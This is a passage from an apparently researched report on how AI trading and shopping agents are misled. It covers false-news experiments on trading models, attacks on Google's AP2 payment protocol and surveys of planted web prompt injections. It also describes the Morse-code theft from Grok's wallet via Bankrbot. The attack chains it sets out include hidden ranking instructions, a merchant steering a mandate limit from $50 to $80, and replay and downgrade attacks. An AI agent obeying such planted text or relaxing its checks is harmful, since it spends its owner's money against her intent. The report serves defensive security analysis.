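Better models resisted the misleading data only in some cases. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators but acted on the two false reports 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 per cent of runs overall. It ignored both reports on the two stocks it did not own, but they changed its decision on the three it already owned between 33 and 100 per cent of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected when the fabricated item was labelled as adversarial, as in most of these tests. When the researchers removed the label and put the item at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46 per cent of the time. They tested GPT-5 only with the label, so its 45 per cent rate may have been higher without it.

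The experiments placed no real orders. To estimate the financial effect of the agent's decisions, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of past prices for six stocks with an agent that could spend $20,000. Each false item of good news led it to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of stock. A single item hardly affected the agent's profit. After a sustained campaign of false good news, the agent ended $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, and after false bad news it ended $309 worse off. The attacker could control what the agent bought but not how prices moved afterward. An attacker who wanted to profit would need their own money to trade ahead of the agents.

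Two other simulations support this. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake news to trading agents. One agent's return fell to 5.26 per cent, and its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. Another agent kept steady returns even though the fake stories still drove its decisions, because it followed a fixed procedure that limited how it could act on them. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) made smaller changes to the tone and emphasis of financial texts and, according to Wang and Saxena, succeeded 26.67 per cent of the time on Bitcoin data. The studies measured success differently, but false facts seem to influence agents more than slanted wording does. Wang and Saxena found the same in their own tests, with success rates of 79 per cent for false facts and 51 per cent for vague claims about market mood.

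### What the agent could have noticed

The workshop's agent has orders to buy a pallet of oak when the price drops below $2,000. Third parties could mislead it by persuasion, by a lie or by accident.

| What reaches the agent | Example | What in its context could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A timber site lists its own oak first, with a "best seller" badge | The badge and the position are in plain view |
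| Deliberate falsehood | A seller offers ash as oak at $1,950 | Only something else in the context that contradicts the listing |
| Honest error | A price feed drops a digit and reports $215 instead of $2,150 | Earlier prices, if the error is large |

There is nothing to detect in persuasion, because the agent can already see that a product is preselected or at the top of the list. The difficulty is getting the agent to give those facts the right weight, and an instruction to ignore position did not do this.

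A false report that a chief executive is under arrest can have the same words as a true one. A filter that reads one news item at a time and either blocks it or lets it through must then treat both alike, so if it blocks 90 per cent of the false reports, it also blocks 90 per cent of the true ones. Wang and Saxena conclude that only information outside the text, such as its source or what the agent already knows about the market, can separate them. Their argument depends on the two kinds of report being indistinguishable. Some false reports are badly written, but a careful liar can copy the wording of a real bulletin.

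GPT-4o's immunity to fake indicators fits this account, since its context included the genuine indicators, which contradicted the fake ones, but nothing that contradicted the arrest. The agents could also check which company a report was about, and when the researchers applied a report naming one company to another company's stock, it changed the decision only 7 per cent of the time.

Honest errors may be easier to catch than lies because nobody is trying to make them plausible. Any agent with a record of past oak prices has reason to doubt a price of $215. But if the feed reports $1,990 when the real price is $2,050, the agent sees the price drop it was waiting for and buys. It can't tell this error from a competent lie. Checking the source doesn't help, because the error comes from a supplier that the owner chose to trust. If the supplier signs its data, the signature on the wrong price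 will be valid.

### When many agents share a model or a feed

Human buyers make different mistakes. If a thousand people read a false report and each independently has a 50% chance of believing it, about 500 will. The number will be between roughly 470 and 530 about 95% of the time.

Copies of one agent tend to be fooled together, as the thousand workshops that run one model would be. One part of Wang and Saxena's study paired 22 kinds of fabricated event with the 15 stocks, and nearly half the pairs changed the agent's decision every time. For a given text and stock, the decision often changed either nearly every time or almost never. The average success rate therefore reflects how many texts work more than how many agents a text will fool. If a thousand such agents each placed a $16,000 order because of the same false report, their orders would total $16 million in the same direction.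 Wang and Saxena did not simulate how such orders would affect prices.

Real agents would be less uniform, since their owners hold different stocks and give different instructions. On a subset of five stocks, the false reports succeeded 70 per cent of the time against an agent set to trade aggressively and 28 per cent against one set to trade cautiously. Using different models offers less protection. Wang and Saxena presented the 12 most effective false reports as ordinary headlines to four models from three companies, and each model changed its decision 46 to 72 per cent of the time.

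When many buyers use the same model, it can distort a market even if nobody lies. In the mock shop, Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, so sellers would have gained or lost customers without changing anything.

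Consulting several agents does not help if they all read the same feed. Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents discuss each stock before a fourth decided whether to trade. False items changed the decision 74 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for a single agent, because the discussion led all three analysts to agree with the false report. The rate fell to 9 per cent when the analysts worked separately and an aggregator checked their assessments against each other. The workshop's two-out-of-three rule for payment addresses can fail in the same way. If the merchant's website and invoices take the address from the same database, a single wrong entry accounts for two of the three votes.

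## Security analysis of a payment protocol built on signed mandates

An owner can reduce how much money she loses when her agent believes false reports. She signs a set of limits herself, and companies outside the agent check each purchase against them. Google published a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Researchers who studied AP2 in 2026 found ways to get a bad purchase through without forging a signature. In the clearest case, a merchant influences the limits before the owner signs them.

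### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification released in April 2026, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Job | Can a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order and drafts the mandates | Expected |
| Merchant | Signs the final order and checks the agent's authority to buy it | Allowed |
| Credential provider | Holds the buyer's payment details and releases a payment token for an approved purchase | Allowed |
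| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment | Allowed |
| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer what she is about to approve and obtains her consent | Forbidden |

One company can fill several roles. The firm that supplies the shopping agent might also hold the customer's card details or run the screen that serves as the trusted surface.

The specification treats any role that a model handles as a potential attacker. It therefore keeps models out of the trusted surface and requires every check to run in ordinary code, even where a model handles the rest of the role's messages. This follows the NCSC's advice to assume that someone may manipulate the model and to limit the damage.

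### Two mandates and one hash

Suppose the workshop's owner is at her desk and asks her agent for a pallet of oak. The agent assembles an order with the timber merchant, and the merchant signs a record of its items, price and seller. The agent then drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate, for the merchant, authorizes this order. The Payment Mandate, for the payment companies, authorizes a payment of a given amount from a given card or account to a given payee. The trusted surface shows her the contents of the mandates, and she approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.

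Both mandates contain the same hash, a short digest of the merchant's signed record. If anyone changes the price or swaps an item, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the mandates. For the same reason, a thief who copies the Payment Mandate can't use it for another order. Keeping the mandates separate also protects the buyer's privacy, because the payment companies can check the amount and the payee without learning what the buyer bought.

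The signature on a mandate may not be the buyer's. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, the buyer has a digital credential from an issuer such as her bank, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the buyer approves the contents on its trusted surface. Merchants and payment companies must then trust that company to obtain her consent and to prevent the agent from accessing the key.

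The hash proves that two mandates concern the same order, but not that the user wanted it. The specification's scope excludes how the agent works out what the user wants.

### Buying in the owner's absence

When the buyer is present, she sees the final order before anything happens, and the specification notes that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job. AP2 is more useful when she is away, because nobody is there to check the order.

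Before she leaves, she approves *open* mandates, which contain conditions instead of an order. Later the agent finds an order that meets the conditions and signs *closed* mandates for it with its own key. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief cannot use the mandate without the agent's private key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate it is based on.

The workshop's standing instruction to buy a pallet of oak when the price drops below $2,000 could become two open mandates. The open Checkout Mandate would list the merchant's product code for the oak, a quantity of one, and the timber merchant as the only permitted seller. The open Payment Mandate would set a maximum of $1,999.99 and name the timber merchant as the only payee. When the merchant signs an order at $1,950, the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider then compares the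 amount and the payee with the owner's limits before it releases a payment token.

These limits would stop some of the mistakes that agents make when third parties mislead them.

| What happens | What the checks do |
|---|---|
| A price feed wrongly reports $1,990, and the merchant's order is for $2,050 | The credential provider refuses, because the amount is above the maximum |
| An email persuades the agent to pay a different company | The credential provider refuses, because the company isn't on the list of payees |
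| The merchant ships ash under the product code for oak | Nothing, because the code matches |
| The merchant raises its price from $1,700 to $1,950 when it learns the limit | Nothing, because $1,950 is within the limit |

This is a real advance on x402, whose facilitator never sees the owner's instructions. An AP2 credential provider receives limits that the owner approved.

The merchant checks the conditions on items and sellers, while the payment companies check those on amounts and payees. A dishonest merchant that substitutes a different product is therefore also the party responsible for refusing the order. The credential provider can't catch the substitution because it receives only a hash of the order. To detect it, someone would have to compare the two mandates in a dispute.

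AP2's documentation makes constraints optional, so an open Payment Mandate can have the right format without a maximum amount or a list of payees. A verifier must refuse if it finds a constraint it doesn't recognise, but it doesn't have to refuse when a constraint is missing.

A spending limit can also be ambiguous. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example below it uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes $50 as 5000 and another reads that figure as dollars, the limit becomes $5,000. The *SoK* survey warned of this kind of unit error.

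### What version 0.2 changed

Version 0.1 of AP2 had three mandates, called Intent, Cart and Payment, and mainly covered purchases made with the user present. The original roadmap described this version as a start on the core architecture, with support for card payments. Version 0.2, released on 28 April 2026, reduced the mandates to two, gave each an open and a closed form, and added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

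On the same day, Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance's payments working group will continue developing AP2 alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording which actions a user authorized.

Version 0.2 also added defences against replay, in which someone uses a genuine mandate a second time or attaches it to another transaction. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Lan and colleagues, who found flaws in version 0.1 that allowed both without detection. The hash of the order, the hash of the open mandate and the agent's public key make replay harder.

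An attacker may be able to bypass these defences by steering the agent back to version 0.1, which lacks them. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the agent's search for the merchant and answers first. His reply identifies the protocol by an address that matches the real one except for the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that compares addresses loosely accepts the reply and connects to a service that supports only version 0.1. Every later signature check still passes. An agent that requires an exact match and refuses to fall back is safe from this attack.

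Replay also remains possible in version 0.2 if the companies involved don't keep track of purchases. The specification forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the documentation says to treat the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule needs enforcement from outside the model. The documentation suggests keeping the signing key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate first. Credential providers and payment networks may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

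Suppose a manipulated agent signs three orders for oak at $1,950 each under the same open mandate, and neither the code around its key nor the payment companies reject them. The workshop pays $5,850, although the owner approved only one purchase below $2,000. AP2 has a constraint that caps total spending across repeated purchases, but it works only if a verifier keeps a running total.

Protocols other than AP2 also have gaps between approval and payment. According to Aviv and colleagues, the *SoK* survey by Mao and colleagues found recurring classes of attack across seven protocols for agentic commerce, including AP2. Aviv and colleagues also cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found no protocol that fully ensured both the integrity of the authorization and accountability for the settlement.

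### Hidden text in a shoe listing

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether a merchant could influence an AP2 purchase before the user signed anything. They built a shopping system that used the older set of three mandates and invented customer data, with the user present. Separate agents played the shopper's assistant, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

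Every run used the same request for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes. The researchers left the listings clean in ten runs, and in another ten they hid an instruction in one product's description telling the model to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten of those runs and in none of the clean ones. In six of the ten, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product partially matched the request, so its top ranking is weaker evidence of the instruction's effect.

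With ten successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent, by the usual 5 per cent standard. The researchers used one request, one model and texts they wrote by hand, so the result might not carry over to other shops or newer models. Still, the difference from the clean runs is too large to attribute to chance.

The experiment measured which product came first in the list, not what anyone bought. In this mode, the user still had to pick a product, approve the cart and authorize the payment, and she might have noticed that the shoes were the wrong brand. Product order barely changed people's choices in Cherep and colleagues' experiment, though a person may give more weight to a recommendation from her own assistant.

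The same ranking would matter more if the user were absent, because the agent would choose the top product itself. AP2's checks would let the purchase through if the product, seller and price met the user's conditions. A user who listed exact product codes would be safe from this attack, but one who asked for any suitable shoe under $150 would not. Debi and colleagues didn't test purchases made in the user's absence.

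In a separate attack, a dishonest user asked the system for other customers' data. The system exposed another account's data in two of ten runs and made a partial attempt in three more. In the example Debi and colleagues describe, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking. Version 0.2 of the protocol makes the credential provider responsible for verifying access and requires such checks to run in ordinary code. A system that lets a model decide whose data to open would break that rule, so this result is better evidence about the researchers' implementation than about the protocol.

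### Forty-eight threats and a score

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 more broadly. They listed every threat they could find, from a company's key setup to the storage of receipts, and grouped the 48 threats into five families.

| Family | Threats | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | A valid mandate doesn't match what the buyer intended | Catalogue text leads the agent to draft a mandate that is too broad |
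| Authority spoofing | 9 | Verifiers attribute an approval to the wrong party | An attacker steals a signing key |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | 13 | An agent relies on a fake or altered component | An agent connects to a merchant's impostor |
| State-binding failures | 9 | What happens differs from the conditions the buyer approved | An attacker replays a mandate |
| Accountability failures | 7 | The records don't show who was responsible | A marketplace's name hides the real seller |

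To check for omissions, the researchers ran an automated threat-modelling tool on descriptions of the same systems. It produced 124 entries, all of which matched threats already on their list. The tool missed 16 of the researchers' 48 threats, but two outside reviewers accepted all 16 as valid and distinct after resolving one disagreement. The descriptions included the researchers' own account of how AP2 works, which may have made the tool's list more like theirs.

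The researchers scored each threat separately for five kinds of deployment. In the simplest, one agent shops and another sells. In the other four, each side has its own tool server, each side is a team of smaller agents, a marketplace sits in front of several sellers, or both sides share one tool server. Eight threats scored at least 7.0 out of 10, the start of the High band, in at least one deployment.

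The score averages two numbers and applies a discount. The first is the flaw's score under CVSS, the standard method for rating the severity of software flaws. The second is the sum of ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an AI agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. In pre-signing context poisoning, an attacker plants text that influences a mandate before anyone signs it. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.3 because an attacker can exploit it remotely, without special access, and change what the buyer authorizes. Its agent factors are as follows:

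| Factors | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction between agents | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unpredictable output, planning, awareness of context, opacity | 1 | 4 |
| Ability to modify itself | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 6.5. The discount factor is 0.97, because the evidence comes from demonstrations and not from attacks in the wild, so the final score is

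(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

This score is only just High. If a rater had given 0.5 for opacity instead of 1, the score would be 6.9, which is Medium. Eight outside raters applied the same method to 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. Raters evidently apply the scoring rules consistently, but the study doesn't test whether a higher score means a greater loss.

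Replay shows why the severity bands need careful interpretation. Its CVSS score of 8.9 is higher than that of context poisoning, but it gets fewer points for agent factors because much of the attack is ordinary software abuse. Its final score is 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 when several can reuse the same mandate at once, both rated Medium. The lower agent-factor score does not reduce the loss to an owner who has paid three times for one pallet of oak.

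### How a $50 limit became $80

Aviv and colleagues built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together cover the eight High threats. In one, a user wants to buy a camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the purchase happens. Her shopping agent is a team of smaller agents, one of which compares each draft mandate with her request. Its original instructions were to raise an alarm if the amount was above her limit or a restriction was missing.

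1. An update to that agent's instructions allows it to accept such differences when the circumstances seem to justify them.
2. The merchant adds terms to its catalogue. They claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
4. The shopping agent copies the range into the draft mandate. Since it has no payee to copy, it leaves out the list of permitted payees.
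5. The checking agent reads the merchant's terms, finds both differences justified and raises no alarm.
6. The trusted surface shows the user a camera with an expected price of $50, and describes the $80 ceiling and the open choice of payee as room for the checkout. She approves.
7. The merchant signs an order for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

| | What the user asked for | Open mandates she approved | Closed mandates the agent signed |
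|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One camera | One camera | The same camera |
| Price | At most $50 | $50 to $80 | $80 |
| Payee | The seller, presumably | No restriction | The merchant |

Every signature is valid, and every check passes. The credential provider compares $80 with a maximum of $80. The merchant has in effect helped write the rule meant to restrain it, so the policy checks reject less and the merchant is effectively authorized to do more.

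Because the payee list is missing, another merchant could also collect up to $80 by persuading the agent that its offer meets the user's conditions, unless the open Checkout Mandate has its own list of permitted sellers.

The researchers stress that the attack fails if any one of its steps is missing. The merchant normally can't change the instructions another company gives its agent, so it must either influence that company's software releases or happen to find an agent whose instructions are already too loose. The user also has to approve a screen that shows the $80 ceiling. She had asked for a $50 limit and could have refused, so it's fair to call this an attack on her attention as well as on the agent. But the screen gave her a plausible reason for the higher figure, and the agent didn't warn her as it was supposed to.

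The demonstration shows that the attack chain can work on the researchers' system, but it doesn't measure how often users would fall for it. A merchant would gain $30 per camera but leave a signature on every overcharge. That should deter many merchants, although a merchant accused of overcharging would have a strong defence, since the signed record would show that the buyer had agreed to $80.

The researchers propose a fix for each step. Companies should treat an agent's instructions as software, record every change to them, and move the alarm rule into ordinary code. Merchants' text could still supply a price but never a reason for a higher limit. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, state plainly when payees are unrestricted, and refuse any maximum above the user's limit.

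That last refusal is difficult because the user gave her limit to the shopping agent in ordinary language, and the trusted surface cannot use a language model to interpret it. If the surface relies on the agent to pass on the limit, a manipulated agent can report $80 instead of $50. The check works if she enters $50 on the trusted surface herself, before any merchant's text has reached the agent. She then chooses the limit directly, as the user chooses the files in the safer of Miller's two Unix commands.

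### Risk data that nobody signs

Another of the five demonstrations does not require deceiving a model. A fraudster has a stolen card number and wants to spend with it without triggering the extra check, such as a one-time code, that would reach the real cardholder. He runs his own shopping agent, which sends the Payment Mandate along with risk data that the payment companies use to decide whether a purchase looks suspicious.

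According to Aviv and colleagues, the shopping agent in Google's reference implementation fills in this data and can change it, and no verifier checks where it came from. The fraudster gives his purchase a low risk score and claims the cardholder has passed the extra check. The credential provider releases the payment token because the score is low, and the payment processor skips the one-time code because the check is marked as passed.

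The companies have made the same mistake as an agent that believes a fake invoice, although their software is ordinary code. They accepted a statement about the purchase from the person with the most reason to lie about it. The signature on the mandate doesn't help, because it doesn't cover that statement.

The documentation for version 0.2 differs from the code that Aviv and colleagues describe. There, risk data is an optional field inside the Payment Mandate, and the trusted surface collects it when creating the mandate. If companies followed that design and accepted only risk data inside the signed mandate, an agent could no longer alter the data after signing. Companies would still have to decide which trusted surfaces to accept, since a fraudster could try to run one. The researchers recommend that verifiers reject any risk data that lacks a signature from an authorized source.

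The remaining two demonstrations also exploit conventional weaknesses. In one, a payments platform keeps every shop's payment tokens in one place without recording which shop each belongs to, so one shop can collect tokens issued to a rival's customers.

In the other, several companies share a server of tools. A competing shop registers a tool under almost the same name as the official one, receives some of the shopping agent's requests and learns the details of live transactions. It then uses those details to call tools reserved for the credential provider. The provider, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, answers because the call arrived through a legitimate channel.

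Of the five demonstrations, only the camera purchase depends on planted text to manipulate a model. Companies that adopt AP2 will therefore need ordinary software security as well as defences against manipulated agents.

### What a testbed can show

Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, since Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. They wrote their own version of each deployment and introduced the weaknesses that the attacks needed. A real credential provider might separate its customers' tokens properly, or a real wallet might refuse to approve a mandate that names no payee. The researchers acknowledge that other companies' systems may not fail in exactly the same way. They also did not trace the payments beyond AP2, so card networks and banks might have stopped some of them.

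They also built a scanner that examines an AP2 system's source code and configuration, compares how different roles interpret the same fields, and can run test attacks. With all its parts switched on, it found 14 of 18 weaknesses across four deployments.

| Deployment | Weaknesses to find | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Each side has its own server of tools | 5 | 4 |
| Each side is a team of agents | 5 | 3 |
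| Marketplace | 2 | 1 |
| Both sides share a server of tools | 6 | 6 |

All four misses were among the nine cases of semantic manipulation, and the scanner found all nine of the other cases. It detected context poisoning in the marketplace and on the shared server but missed it in all five runs of the deployment with teams of agents. The camera attack uses a team of agents, so a clean result from this scanner should not reassure a company with a similar design.

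This pattern makes sense because a missing signature check is visible in the code, but a model's tendency to accept a catalogue's contents as true may not be. The scanner's own test attacks also failed to expose context poisoning in any deployment. The researchers report no false alarm rate and leave that measurement for tests on real systems.

### The maintainers' position

The protocol's maintainers write in its documentation that AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so developers must treat all models and agents as potential attackers. The maintainers don't claim that mandates prevent manipulation. This is a general design position, not a reply to a particular study, but it is consistent with the researchers' view that a merchant may be able to influence what an agent chooses.

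The maintainers argue that the constraints make the consequences tolerable when planted text leads an agent to a poor purchase, because enforcing them strictly limits the worst outcome. They add that the merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer. An owner who accepts that her agent will sometimes choose badly may value a firm limit on the loss more than a small improvement in the agent's judgement.

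The camera attack is a counterexample to the stronger reading of this argument. Nobody could charge more than the $80 limit, but the user had wanted a limit of $50. Constraints reliably limit the loss only if the agent didn't choose them under a merchant's influence, or if the user reads them closely enough to notice a bad one. Each limit also covers only one purchase, so a user with several active open mandates has to add up their limits to find the total possible loss. The documentation recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and that agents give users a way to manage the ones still active.

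If the workshop's owner enters the $2,000 limit on the trusted surface and selects the timber merchant from a list she keeps there, a later email to the agent cannot change either limit. If the agent instead fills in both and asks her to confirm, a stranger who influenced the draft needs her to overlook the change only once. The signed limits will then authorize payments she did not intend.

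## Attacks and losses reported outside the laboratory

Aviv and colleagues attacked AP2 systems they had built themselves. Other agents already browse the open web and control live wallets, and since late 2025 security companies, academics and the cryptocurrency press have published accounts of attacks on them. Showing that a third party took an owner's money by misleading her agent requires evidence that the hostile text existed, that money left, and that the text was the reason. Most accounts include evidence only that the text existed. Where money did leave, the evidence that the text was the reason is usually the weakest part of the account.

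### Planted text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is one of the few web surveys to report both how many pages it covered and how many contained planted instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion page addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups of similar cases, to remove innocent uses such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted texts on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

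Website operators wrote about 81 per cent of these texts. Ordinary users wrote 220 of them, in comments and other contributions on 127 pages. Much of the concern about agents that read the web is about strangers leaving text on other people's sites, which was rare in this archive. But Common Crawl contains little from the large social networks, where strangers write most of the content.

The researchers added 3,312 texts they found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, then sorted the whole collection by purpose. One text can have several purposes.

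| Apparent purpose | Planted texts | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

None of the categories covers requests for payment.

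The texts also seldom worked. The researchers took 100 of them, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows which passages its author had hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The tests covered only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would act on what it had read.

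The earlier estimate of a 52 per cent yearly risk for the workshop's agent assumed that one page in 1,000 was hostile. At one page in 124,000, an agent that reads 100 pages a day would meet a planted text about once every three and a half years. If it obeys 2 per cent of them, its chance of obeying at least one in a year is about 0.6 per cent, and it would most likely just produce a list of random numbers.

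That is too optimistic for an agent that someone is targeting. Criminals push their pages up the search results and send email, so an agent doesn't encounter their text at random. The survey could also detect only instructions that used familiar phrases, so it would have missed false data and unfamiliar wording.

Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and found much the same. Most of the texts were pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, or messages meant to keep AI crawlers away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Malicious texts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. If the count rose only from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Even a rise of several hundred might come from one operator, since a single website accounted for 1,262 of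 the texts in Khodayari and colleagues' study.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. It gives percentages but no totals. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content checks (9.5 per cent). The article begins with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces. That notice is also web page text written to control a machine, so a raw count of such texts would include some that are not attacks.

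### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library would find it. Text hidden from human readers, and repeated in metadata for search engines, presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH to a given address, and paying in cryptocurrency produced a fake licence key.

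The attack relies mainly on the false premise that the library needs a licence key. Software often needs one, and a developer who had told her agent to get the library running might well have approved a $3 purchase. The site offered human visitors the same payment options.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are weak evidence of how often each model would pay, because Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each one. A model that pays one time in five would probably pass a single test. A spending limit might not have changed the result, since few owners would set one below $3.

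There is no sign that the trick worked outside the sandbox. The attacker's Ethereum address had received only payments larger than the trick asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the address in earlier scams. Outsiders can rarely check for victims, but here they can check the Ethereum payments because the ledger is public. Card payments went through the payment company Stripe, and only Stripe and the attacker can see whether any agent made one.

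Later descriptions went further than this evidence. Zscaler itself cites its sandbox tests as proof of "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's public database of AI incidents then listed the case under the title *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). A language model wrote the summary, which describes the two campaigns Zscaler found as having resulted in financial losses, although Zscaler documented none. Anyone who uses the database to count thefts, including an agent looking for a second source, would count one that nobody has shown to have happened.

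The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site labeled it DeBank's authoritative address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites to trust. When the real site was also in the context, every model rejected the fake. Without the real address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the context included other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the context contained no other sources. This fits the experiments with false news, in which agents resisted false data better when their context contained something that contradicted it.

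*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) lists planted texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites in April 2026. Of the two that concern money, one is in a comment in the page's code and gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and payment steps, and the other sends AI systems to a Stripe donation page. Several of the rest read like jokes or protests against automated readers, such as a request for a poem about corn.

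Sewani reports no victim of the PayPal text but takes its detail as a sign that the writer meant it for immediate use. It could as easily be a prank. A thief trying to avoid notice would ask for $3 rather than $5,000, and the PayPal account in Unit 42's list has the same name as one of the websites that carried the text.

He also suspects organised tools because several sites share similar wording. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of their texts. They saw no evidence of coordination, and people may be copying one another.

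Unit 42 described the same PayPal text a month before Forcepoint did. Unit 42 also described a page that pushed agents to buy running shoes, and Zscaler later linked that site to the operator of the licence scam, so the three companies' findings are not independent. Counting each operator once, the payment pages they reported come from about five sources: the licence scammer, the owner of the PayPal page, two sites seeking donations, and a page that steered agents towards a paid subscription.

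In one of Unit 42's cases, the attacker sought an agent's approval rather than its money. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt has worked on a checker in use.

### A gift and a message in Morse code

On 4 May 2026 money did leave a wallet. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* describes Bankr as an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency on orders written in ordinary language. Its bot on X, Bankrbot, had assigned a wallet to Grok, which replies to posts that mention it. The accounts of that night give this sequence:

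1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, which unlocked wider powers to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok.
3. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, which was a request to Bankrbot to send tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

The transfer certainly happened, since it is recorded on the Base network's public ledger and Bankrbot announced it. The steps before it are less certain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the command path from posts on X. According to Crypto News Live's *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker's account disappeared before anyone had saved the original message. Nobody outside the companies can now check the message's wording or whether the Morse code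 was necessary.

Crypto News Live, a blog and not a strong source, says the tokens were worth $184,530 at the time. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. Estimates would normally differ somewhat, because the price of a small token moves quickly and selling 3 billion at once would lower it.

The attacker seems to have returned most of the money. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that 80 per cent was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker, which would leave a loss of about $35,000. TodayOnChain also reports that a majority was returned. The recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation, and it is less well documented than the theft because both sources summarise other outlets' articles.

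On this account, someone asked Grok to decode a puzzle and it did, without having to be convinced of anything false. The theft was possible because Bankrbot had power over the wallet and took orders from an account that repeats other people's words on request. Bankrbot was a confused deputy, and a rule that it must ignore orders in Grok's replies would have stopped the theft even if Grok remained as easy to fool. In that respect the case resembles the transfer that Patlan and colleagues obtained with a plain reply on X.

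More unusually, the attacker shrank R, the set of actions that the policy checks refuse, by giving the victim an NFT. The check ran in ordinary code and apparently worked as its developers intended, but it granted powers according to what the wallet held, and anyone can send an NFT to a wallet. An owner who relies on a check therefore also has to consider who can change the facts it depends on.

### Fourteen wallets and an unsettled cause

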